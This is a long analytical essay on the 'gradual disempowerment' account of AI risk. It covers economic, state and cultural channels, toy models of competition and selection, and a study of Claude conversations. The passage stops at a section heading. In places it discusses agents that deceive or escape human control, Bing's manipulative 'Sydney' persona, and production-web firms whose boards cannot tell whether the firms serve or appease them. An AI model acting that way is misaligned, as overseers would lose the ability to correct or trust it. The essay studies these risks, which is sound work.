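In the cultural part of their argument, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who hold them, while others exploit people. But even harmful ideas have always needed people to carry them, and communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to lose out to others.

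A made-up example shows how the limit works. Suppose each follower of a cult converts 0.3 other people a year on average, and the cult's practices kill a tenth of its followers each year. The cult grows by 20% a year. If a more extreme version converts people at the same rate but kills half of its followers each year, it shrinks by 20% a year and eventually disappears. Now suppose AI systems write the cult's texts, run its accounts and recruit for it. The extreme version can then keep spreading however many of its followers die.

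Kulveit and colleagues think an early, mostly harmless case has already occurred. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional and manipulative. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting were then enough to make Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behave similarly.

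Sydney shows that AI systems can store and reproduce a cultural pattern that nobody designed. But it spread largely because people found it fascinating, and AI companies now usually modify their products to suppress it. Companies also run chatbots because people use them, so if an idea killed the users, the chatbot would eventually lose its funding. The old limit on ideas that kill their hosts weakens only to the extent that AI systems can keep running without human customers, so the cultural argument depends on the economic one.

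Harm can occur well before that point. AI systems can test many versions of a message and find the ones that best exploit human weaknesses, much faster than societies learn to resist them. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that cultural losses are especially hard to notice. People know when they have lost a job, but if AI has changed what they want, they may not feel that they have lost anything. This is plausible but hard to test, because tastes have always changed between generations and, on this view, even people's satisfaction with the result wouldn't show that nothing was wrong.

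Humans can undergo relative disempowerment in culture without any decline in what they create. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems make culture mainly for each other, and people either can't understand it or become a resource for one side or another in conflicts they don't follow.

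### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence one another for bad purposes as well as good. A healthy state might restrain a harmful economy, and public opinion might restrain the state. But companies can also use their money to lobby governments and buy media, states can decide what schools teach, and public opinion affects both laws and spending. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

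The three systems could also fail together because the same incentive to replace people affects all of them. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, all three would fail in one case in a thousand, but a shared cause could raise that chance to as much as one in ten. Checks and balances would then help much less, and relying on one system to protect the others can overload it.

But links that work for any purpose can also spread improvements. Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry as an example of economic power that influenced both governments and culture for decades, yet governments eventually restricted smoking over the industry's objections. The argument therefore also depends on the third claim, that people will have less power to push back next time because their governments and employers will need them less.

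### One firm, step by step

CBS News illustrates the economic argument with Hammer Co., an imaginary manufacturer with line workers, managers and a sales team. The story can be extended to the state and to culture.

Suppose the owner first lets an AI agent choose suppliers because she finds the job tedious. The agent does well, and when the purchasing manager retires, she doesn't replace him. She does this because she prefers it, not because a competitor has forced her to.

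Then a rival buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and far more cheaply. In the CBS News version, the owner doesn't want to dismiss people whose families she has known for years, but most customers just want the cheapest hammer, so competition forces her to automate or go out of business.

A few years later she dislikes one of the agents' decisions. She has the legal right to switch them off, but nobody at the firm remembers how to run it without them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how an organisation can keep its formal authority but lose effective control because it has no workable alternative. Experienced staff and a tested backup procedure would help, but they cost money that her rival may not be spending.

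Automation also changes the government's incentives. Suppose Hammer Co. used to pay $6 million a year in wages, taxed at 25%, and made $1 million in profit, taxed at 20%. The government received $1.5 million from the wages and $0.2 million from the profit, so 88% of its revenue from Hammer Co. depended on people having jobs there. After automation, it has to tax the profits of Hammer Co. and its AI supplier, or tax what people buy. If the former workers live on benefits, a tax on their purchases only recovers some of the money the government gave them. Cheap electricity for the factory now helps the budget more than the college that used to train toolmakers, so the finance ministry has a reason to favour the factory even if it bears toolmakers no ill will.

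Every agent in the story has been honest and done its job, yet the former workers have lost much of their leverage. They can't strike. They can stop buying hammers, but by now the firm sells most of its hammers to automated builders of data centres. They can still vote, and if that gets them a decent income, their disempowerment is relative. It could become absolute if the AI companies pay for a successful campaign to cut benefits while rents and energy prices keep rising.

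Hammer Co.'s owner has kept more power than her workers, since she still receives the profits. This is why *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a way of looking at misaligned AI and the concentration of power. For all of humanity to lose influence, and not just most people, the owners must lose control too. Hammer Co.'s owner has partly lost control, because she can't overrule her agents without ruining the firm.

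### Where the account needs competition

Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". That is a claim about selection among firms, states and people. But most of the reasons they give for adopting AI don't require any rivals:

| System | Reason to adopt AI | Does it need rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Competitive pressure | Yes |
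| Economy | Scalability | No, though rivals strengthen it: copying AI also saves a monopolist money |
| Economy | Governance gaps | No: lighter rules make AI cheaper for any employer |
| Economy | Anticipatory disinvestment | No: people only need to expect automation |
| Culture | Plentiful affection, patience and advice | No: people want these things |
| Culture | Slow learning about new risks | No |
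| Culture | Network effects | No, but they need other people to adopt AI first |
| State | Geopolitical competition | Yes |
| State | Administrative efficiency | No |
| State | Enhanced control | No: a ruler without foreign enemies may still fear his own army |

The third claim doesn't depend on competition either. Citizens lose leverage over a government once it can do without them, whether it automated to keep up with a rival or to save money.

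The main effect of competition is to make it harder for anyone to keep relying on people while others switch to AI. Without it, some firms would keep their workers, and some countries would keep human judges and soldiers, because they valued having people in those roles. These firms and countries could serve as examples or help others recover. Under strong enough competition, they would shrink or switch to AI too. So convenience and cost can explain how people start to lose influence and how that loss spreads, but the prediction that nearly everyone will end up in the same position depends heavily on competition.

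Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, provide a way to estimate how much competition adds in the case of firms. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker gets the whole saving. The worker then spends less, but that loss is spread over every firm in the market. Let *s* be the saving per task, *ℓ* the spending lost and *N* the number of firms. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate given by *k*. Unless it reaches zero or 100% first, the share of tasks that each firm automates is

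$$\alpha = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}$$

Suppose, in illustrative proportions from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, that a worker costs $100 and AI does the same task for $30, so the firm saves $70 and the market loses $35 in spending. With ten firms, each bears only $3.50 of that loss and keeps automating until the next task costs $66.50 to integrate. A monopolist bears the whole $35 and stops at $35, so competition almost doubles the amount of automation. If AI cost $80 instead, a monopolist would save only $20 per task and wouldn't automate at all, while the ten firms still would. In this version of the model, competition matters most when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI is cheap and easy enough to integrate, a monopolist replaces everyone too.

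The model covers only costs and sales, so it leaves out people who hand over decisions because it makes life easier. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the RAND think tank, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that losing control to AI might not feel like a loss and "could feel like a convenience, a relief". The subtlest form he identifies is agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but determines which options people see. A town council that asked its AI for three possible budgets and debated them carefully would still make the final decision, but it would never learn of the options the AI left out.

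## Would people with capable AI advisers really let this happen, and is it happening?

If AI systems do as they are told and are capable enough to replace managers and officials, they should also be able to warn people that they are losing control and advise them on what to do about it. The town council that debated three budgets could have asked a second AI what the first had left out. A shareholder could ask for advice before voting to let an AI run the company, and a senator could do the same before backing a law that lets an AI decide who gets benefits. Most people with power want to keep it, so they have good reason to ask. Partly for this reason, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the paths to disempowerment that don't involve power-seeking AI much less worrying than those that do.

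In the online discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replies that even fully aligned personal AI representatives won't necessarily solve important collective action problems in our favour. In these problems, everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better by going ahead.

Suppose two firms are the same size, and the owner of one asks her AI to make it as strong as possible. Her rival asks his AI to do the same for his firm but requires human approval for every major decision. If waiting for approval makes his firm shrink by 2% a month relative to hers, it will be about 30% of the size of hers after five years. Even if his adviser warns him about this from the start, he still has to choose between keeping control and keeping his firm competitive.

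This explains why firms that insist on human approval might shrink, but not why people in general would lose power. The owner of the winning firm still receives the profits and, if her agents obey her, decides how to spend them. She has reason to keep that right even without an agreement with anyone else. To lose it, she must give up more than daily management. She might do so knowingly if the arrangement keeps her rich for life and she doesn't much care who runs the firm afterwards, but it is harder to believe that nearly all owners would.

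The advisers might also be less useful than the objection requires. The companies that sell AI assistants set the rules for them, and an assistant barred from helping with anything unlawful may not help citizens organise a tax strike against a government that ignores them. People also have to act on the advice. Scientists have given governments detailed warnings about climate change for decades, but governments have responded much more slowly than the warnings called for.

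### Can owners and voters keep power without working?

Retired people don't work and can't strike, yet politicians in most democracies try hard to please them. Shareholders can live off companies they don't work for. Perhaps everyone could live like this, with AI doing the work while people keep their shares and votes.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge replies by extending the comparison with the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they should have done very well out of new industries that needed enormous investment. Yet within one or two centuries they were minor players at best, even in countries where nobody took their land by force.

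One reason is that wealth took a new form. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, so industrialists who started with little could become richer than landowners. Aristocrats could in theory have bought a share of everything, as people do today with index funds, but most of the growth was in new firms, which are hard for outsiders to buy into. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that an American today can't invest directly in the AI company xAI through a workplace pension, but the sultan of Oman can. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 shows that the public can eventually buy into such firms, but only after years in which the gains went to private investors.

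Millidge argues that even if humans owned all the capital, they would not capture all the returns from it. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus. He had no idea what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. AI agents working in businesses that human investors don't understand could keep some of the gain in the same way.

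Small leaks add up. If newcomers get a fraction *λ* of the value in each round of investment, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is

$$s_n = (1-\lambda)^n$$

With a leak of 1%, the share halves in 69 rounds, and with a leak of 10%, in about seven. Millidge thinks newcomers today probably get more than half, and that faster growth makes the rounds shorter. His argument assumes that the original owners never get any of the newcomers' wealth back through purchase, marriage or tax, which makes the decline look more certain than it is.

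The larger difficulty is that the newcomers who displaced the aristocrats were people. For the leaks to take wealth away from humanity, AI agents would have to keep what they earn. At present their earnings belong to firms, which belong to shareholders. Millidge assumes independent agents that build up their own capital, but he says there is little direct economic incentive to create them. Without such agents, his argument so far explains how wealth moves between people.

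His remaining reason doesn't have this problem. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they invest in, because managers know more and care more about any one company than a shareholder with a stake in hundreds. AI managers could make that gap much wider while shareholders still legally own everything. Millidge expects people to keep political power for longer than economic power, and thinks almost everyone might become far richer than today while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

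Others expect existing owners to become more secure. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything people can.) Trammell argues that if AI makes the world more stable, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. If they are right, some people keep a great deal of power, but those who own little are no better off than in Millidge's version.

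Ownership is also riskier for people who can't work. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments has no other income if they stop. She relies on courts and legislatures to protect those payments, yet the state is one of the systems that would no longer depend on her.

The same doubt applies to votes. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares voters to kings, who started with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. But English kings lost power through open conflict, not gradually and unnoticed, and voters who lost their influence in the same way would certainly know about it. Charles I fought a civil war over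 his power and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

Retired people are a better precedent, since they do have influence without working. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and the soldiers and officials are their children. We therefore can't infer from their position how a state would treat its citizens if hardly anyone worked.

### What would make the loss permanent?

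The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would accept this quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, when societies also push back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

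Jedlička imagines a conflict between those whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and those it has displaced. Resistance could grow strong enough to redirect AI development before the most advanced systems exist. He calls this a "social singularity", because the expectation of a technological break causes a social one. He also thinks that countries will diverge, because the European Union has stronger social protections than the United States and China's Communist Party has tighter control over companies. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment therefore seems unlikely to him.

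Jedlička makes a good case that gradual disempowerment would not go smoothly, but his historical examples don't show that people would win. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and a government with automated police wouldn't have to worry about whether its forces sympathised with the rebels. Jedlička also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

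If people can resist at every stage, the account needs to explain why resistance would at some point permanently stop working. Jedlička doesn't press this point, but it may be the most serious gap in the account. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests a possible explanation. Governments focus on visible crises, so the analysts who could have planned ahead leave or spend their time on emergencies. Once a government's capacity for judgement falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution is willing to pay, because AI does the work better and faster.

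In Sahoo's simulation, capacity reaches that threshold in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if citizens have formal ways to contest decisions. The results depend on equations and a threshold that he chose, so they illustrate the idea without showing how likely it is. The idea also fits awkwardly with the assumption that AI stays obedient, because an obedient AI that can run a ministry can presumably train people to run it again, and would if they asked.

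Lost skills therefore seem likely to stay lost only if something prevents people from recovering them. A small group that controls the army and police could block recovery, but then power would be concentrated in a few people, not lost by humanity as a whole. AI systems could block it by resisting, but that is the kind of takeover the account was meant not to require. Competition could also block it, because a country that takes ten years to retrain its officials may fall behind its rivals. In that case the loss lasts as long as the rivalry does. The gradual-disempowerment account explains how a society becomes dependent much better than it explains why the society could never recover.

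### What people hand over to an AI assistant

The argument about advisers depends on people using AI to protect their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence about whether they do. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

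The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation usually doesn't reveal whether this has happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. A severe case might be an assistant confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user handing over decisions in many areas of life.

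| What the conversation could distort | Rated severe | Moderate or severe cases analysed in detail | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 7,200 | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 13,172 | 0.018% of conversations |

Distorted beliefs were the most common severe problem, but handing over actions was more common when moderate cases were included. Many of the users who handed over actions wanted complete scripts, often for messages to partners or relatives, and appeared to send them word for word. Some regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for a problem of this kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made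 up about 40% of all conversations.

The severe rates are low enough for small errors in the ratings to matter. The 0.076% for beliefs is about 1,140 conversations, and the model would produce 750 false cases if it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe. When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The study also seems to have missed cases. The first filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it.

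In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. This counts against the hope that capable advisers will keep people in charge, because if users prefer an assistant that takes over their judgement, companies competing for them have a reason to supply one. But a thumbs-up only records how someone felt at the time, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. The share of rated conversations with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or only the mix of users leaving ratings changed.

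The study describes the loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the kind it measures, because people excluded from important systems have fewer actions available to them. The study measures how well someone understands her situation and chooses within it. A translator who loses her job to AI can still have accurate beliefs and act entirely on her own values, so she could count as fully empowered by this measure. The low rates in the study are therefore not much evidence against the gradual-disempowerment account, and high rates wouldn't have been much evidence for it.

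### Why jobs are a poor measure of leverage

Figures on jobs and wages would be slow to show a loss of leverage, although they look more relevant. Labour's share of US income has stayed within a narrow range since the 1950s, and it would hardly change if AI took over a single occupation such as call-centre work. Household consumption could be even slower to fall, because people can keep spending for a while after they lose their wages. Much of the loss of leverage could happen before either figure fell sharply.

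Labour's share could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher oil profits or weaker unions. None of these figures measures leverage directly.

Suppose one call centre keeps all 100 of its workers but installs an AI that could take every call if they walked out. Nobody has lost a job, but a strike would now cost the employer very little. A second call centre replaces 60 of its 100 workers with AI but can't run for a day without the other 40, who may have more leverage than before. Anyone who judged the workers' leverage by job losses alone would rank the two call centres in the wrong order.

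Watching what happens when people refuse to cooperate would be more informative. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. If similar strikes start to fail quickly because production continues without the strikers, workers have lost leverage, even if they all return to their jobs. The same test applies outside work, such as whether a government still backs down when officials refuse to carry out an order.

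### Who makes the decisions?

Figures on the tasks AI does are much easier to find than figures on the decisions people have handed over to it. Companies count output, but they seldom publish how often a manager overrules an AI.

Anthropic is an extreme case of automation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, the company said in its stock market listing filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that each new version directly speeds up development of the next. Writing code is mostly a task rather than a decision, since people can still choose what to build and refuse to release it. But code contains many small decisions, and human reviewers have limited time. If the amount of code grew tenfold and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each line would get a tenth of the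 attention. People could then keep the formal right to decide but use it less and less.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He has not said where the limit should be.

The evidence on governments is thinner. *Who's in Charge?* notes that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. They still decide how to vote, but working out reasons for a position is part of deciding on it, so a politician who gets her arguments from an AI has delegated a little of the decision. None of this shows that a firm or a government can no longer take decisions back from AI, which the account predicts will eventually happen.

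In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that AI executives were arguing publicly over the question. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Axios's sources said it was a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Three days earlier, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had written, without naming Anthropic, that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also without naming Anthropic, had said that offering a cure for cancer in return for all future control was "a terrible sales pitch".

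Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always said it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also accused some rivals of repeating that AI should be just a tool without doing anything different in their products, and described their positioning as "vibes-based" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

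Amodei thinks his critics confuse AI governing the world with AI doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, finds the two increasingly difficult for the industry to separate. The Straits Times reports that in February Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That is consistent with what he wrote in November if he meant something like emergency braking, but less clearly so if he meant deciding which patients get an organ transplant or where police patrol. Each of these decisions looks like a specific task when an official hands it over, but together they make up much of governing.

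The dispute is mild evidence for Jedlička's view, since some of the most powerful people in the industry noticed the issue and objected publicly. All three executives reject a handover of government, but they are also competitors with products to sell, and Anthropic had listed its shares only a week earlier. The loss of control Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if every executive sincerely opposed it, because it requires only many separate decisions to delegate, each of which seems sensible.

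### What would count against the account?

High employment, rising wages and satisfied users would be weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because the account allows for all of them in its early stages. This makes the account hard to test, since someone who believes it can always answer that it is too early to see the effects. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure human and AI influence in the economy, politics and culture, and for plans to identify warning signs. These measures would be more useful if researchers also said in advance which results would make them less worried.

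The claim most worth testing is that societal systems serve people less well once the systems need people less. Suppose labour's share of income fell to 40% in several democracies, and their governments still raised taxes on AI companies when voters wanted them to and the companies didn't. If that continued through several elections, it would be strong evidence against the claim. Norway's experience with oil is some evidence against it, but Norway still needs its workers.

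Trial reversals would also help show how hard delegation is to undo. A tax office that had let AI decide disputed cases for five years could give the decisions back to officials for a few months. If this caused delays and some extra cost but no breakdown, and other organisations could do the same, then delegation would be easier to undo than the account implies. A failed trial would be some evidence of dependence, though poor preparation could also explain it.

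One could also track competing companies over time. If companies that require human approval for major decisions keep their market share for ten years against rivals that don't require it, the pressure to delegate is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues think. The result would mean little if the cautious companies survived only because the law required every company to get human approval.

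## Where do the two mechanisms diverge?

In gradual disempowerment, companies compete with each other, and one that insists on human approval can lose market share. In the selection argument, the competition is among AI agents, and it determines which agents companies copy. Either process could occur without the other. Heavily automated companies could take over an industry even if every agent in it were honest, and dishonest agents could spread even if companies left people as many decisions as before.

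In all, the two accounts differ on four points:

| | Selection argument | Gradual-disempowerment account |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads? | Agent designs | Firms, states and customs that rely less on people |
| Must any AI misbehave? | Yes, if "selfish" means deceiving people or escaping their control; no, if it covers any agent that replaces a worker | No |
| Does it need competition? | Yes, among agents: some designs must get more copies than others | Not for the loss to begin, but probably for it to reach nearly everyone |
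| What does the loss look like? | People give orders and agents evade them | Agents follow orders, but firms and governments no longer need most people |

Agents compete to be copied, while firms compete for customers. Deceptive programs spread in Harris's model even though the model has no rival firms, so a monopolist could also end up using many deceptive agents. It could also hand over its decisions to AI without any selection among agents, simply because its managers would rather not make them.

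### Three runs of a small model

The three runs below use the two terms of the Price equation, selection and transmission (change within each lineage), to show where each kind of loss appears. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published study.

In the obedient run, every agent does as it is told. Half the firms, measured by output, leave 50% of their decisions to humans and half leave 10%, so the average human share is 0.30. No firm ever changes its policy, but the more automated half grows 10% a year faster. After *t* years the average human share is

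$$h(t) = 0.10 + \frac{0.40}{1 + 1.1^{\,t}}$$

In the rule-breaker run, every firm keeps its human share at 0.30. Half the agents at the start are of a design that breaks rules when it pays, and firms copy that design 10% faster. Its share of all agents is

$$q(t) = \frac{1.1^{\,t}}{1 + 1.1^{\,t}}$$

In the monopolist run, a single firm starts with a human share of 0.30 and cuts it by 5% a year because delegating is convenient, so the share after *t* years is 0.30 × 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>.

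| Run | What changes | Start | After 10 years | After 25 years | Price equation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Human share of decisions | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.13 | Selection |
| Rule-breaker | Share of agents that break rules | 50% | 72% | 92% | Selection |
| Monopolist | Human share of decisions | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | Transmission |

In the obedient run, the human share falls because the firms that rely on people become a smaller part of the economy, even though no agent misbehaves and no manager hands over any more decisions. In the rule-breaker run, the human share stays the same, so anyone who tracked only that figure would miss the change. The monopolist has no rivals to differ from, so its selection term is zero and the whole decline in the human share comes from its own choices.

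The monopolist ends up with a lower human share than the competing firms, but this mostly reflects the rates in the example and doesn't show that convenience is a stronger force than competition. Part of the difference is more general, because selection among firms can only change how common the existing policies are. The average in the obedient run can therefore never fall below 10%, and it falls more slowly as the firms at 50% become rare. Harris derives the rule behind this, which biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem. If nothing changes within lineages, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Selection therefore slows as it uses up variety, while a firm can keep cutting its human share until none is left.

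Real firms would probably do both. If every firm in the obedient run also cut its human share by 5% a year, the average would be 0.13 after ten years and 0.04 after 25.

### What the runs leave out

Most importantly, the share of decisions people make doesn't show how much leverage those decisions give them. A board that lets AI make every decision except whether to replace the AI next year makes a tiny share of decisions but keeps a great deal of power, provided it has a replacement to turn to. People at another firm might make half its decisions but have almost no leverage, because all of those decisions are about packaging and the office menu. The figure is also the same whether one owner makes 30% of the decisions or 10,000 employees make 30% between them.

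The obedient and monopolist runs show only delegation. To conclude that delegation leads to gradual disempowerment, one must also accept the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that societal systems serve people less well once the systems depend less on people. The Price equation neither supports nor undermines that claim.

The runs also assume that the growth gap stays at 10% for 25 years. Automated firms might be more fragile than this assumes. With a 10% gap, they grow about 2.6 times as large relative to other firms over ten years, so a disaster once a decade would have to destroy about 61% of their business to cancel their advantage. With a 2% gap, an 18% loss would be enough.

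Harris describes a related risk from biology, called "survival of the flattest". The fastest-growing type of organism can lose in the long run if most small mutations harm it, while a slower-growing type wins because its descendants still do well after small mutations. Experiments on viruses have confirmed this. By analogy, a firm whose profits depend on a hundred agents fitting together exactly might outgrow its competitors, then lose its lead when its supplier updates the model the agents run on.

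### Selection among states

Kulveit and colleagues draw on older work about why societies adopt technologies that many of their members don't want. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory of this in 2015. He explained it in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He had noticed that scholars who studied single inventions in detail found people arguing and making choices throughout, while those who studied centuries found trends that nobody seemed able to stop.

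Dafoe argues that selection operates at several levels. A community can adopt any custom, but to last, a way of living needs resources, which brings it into economic competition, and it must eventually withstand its neighbours' armies. He placed the environment above the economic and military levels, since a society can win its wars and still exhaust its land, and placed culture and psychology below them. Other scholars had said that technology only gives people new options. Dafoe adds that military and economic competition then forces people to take them.

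Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa regime, which lasted more than two centuries. By his account, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Historians doubt that guns disappeared so completely, but Japan did fall far behind in weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

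The case supports both sides of the argument about AI. Japan eventually had to give in, but it had kept to its choice for some 200 years, helped by the sea around it. That is a long time to maintain a policy that competition is supposed to rule out. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined a lot since then, although claims about national security still strongly influence domestic politics.

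People seldom see this kind of selection happen, because they anticipate it. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to learn from crashes. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, and a government that automates its army because it fears a future war does something similar. *Technological Change and the International System* provides some evidence that governments behave this way. In two centuries of data, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more rivals. Changes in the spread of power came before changes in adoption, and governments promoted technology more when they worried about competition. These findings concern the speed of adoption and don't show whether citizens gained or lost.

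Vicarious selection makes the Price equation harder to use. When a state automates because it fears its rivals, it changes its own policy and no state disappears, so the change belongs in the transmission term even though competition caused it. A firm that cuts its human share by 5% a year looks the same from the outside whether its managers like the convenience or fear a rival. Telling the two apart would require comparing the firm with similar firms that have no rivals to fear.

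Dafoe's theory leaves open whether people end up worse off. *Anarchy as Architect*, an article by Morgan MacInnes and others in International Studies Quarterly (2024), takes up that question. In the article's model, as The Intelligence Curse explains it, many kinds of society are technically possible, but only those that can survive competition with other states last. A new technology can therefore make people worse off even if it makes better societies possible.

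In a made-up example, societies score from 1 to 10 on welfare and on competitiveness, and a state survives only if its competitiveness is within two points of its most competitive rival's. At first every state scores 7 on welfare and 5 on competitiveness. A new technology then makes two more kinds of society possible, one scoring 9 on welfare and 5 on competitiveness, and the other scoring 4 and 8. If only the first were possible, every state could adopt it and be better off. But once one state adopts the second, the others need a competitiveness of at least 6 to survive. They can reach that only by adopting it too, so welfare falls from 7 to 4.

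MacInnes and colleagues conclude, in a line that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Their historical examples include bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to equip whole armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. These examples are suggestive, but they leave out a lot, including that iron also equipped the Assyrian empire, which did little for the welfare of the people it conquered.

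The model predicts gradual disempowerment even with perfectly obedient AI if a state that can do without its citizens is more competitive than one that can't. Over the past two centuries, rich and educated populations have made states stronger. AI would have to reverse that relationship, not just weaken it, for this condition to hold.

### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) had already described something very similar among firms. It classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies according to who is accountable, and its "production web" story illustrates harm for which nobody in particular is responsible.

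In the story, software companies sell management assistants that recommend profitable decisions, and managers discover that the assistants can direct the staff without them. Another version writes software, including upgrades to the assistants. Within a few years machines can do almost any job more cheaply than a person. Living standards rise in nearly every country, and most laid-off workers get generous severance pay. Companies that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close. Eventually a group of automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing can supply each other with everything they need. They still sell cheap goods to people but no longer need to.

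Critch and Russell identify two competitive pressures behind this. Automated companies work faster, and they also prefer to trade with each other because those deals close sooner. The obedient run has a fixed growth gap and does not include this preference. Adding the preference would widen the gap as automated firms became more common. If the gap were always a fifth of their market share, for example, they would grow 2% faster with a tenth of the market, 10% faster with half and 18% faster with nine tenths. Firms that rely on people could hold out comfortably for years and then lose ground quickly, so the early record would make the pressure look weaker than it was.

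It is less clear whether the agents in the story are obedient. Each company pursues a mix of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by imitating business leaders. Nobody asked the companies to cause harm, but later their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then people depend on them too heavily to stop them.

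Dependence explains why nobody wants to shut the companies down. Critch and Russell compare it to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. But dependence doesn't explain why the boards can't order the companies to keep running and leave the drinking water alone. A board that gave this order alone might lose business to the others, so competition could still produce the same result. If all the boards gave the order and nothing changed, however, the agents would be disobeying. The production web is a convincing account of how firms could stop needing people, but its ending seems to require either continued competition or agents that have stopped following orders.

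### Enfeeblement without selfish agents

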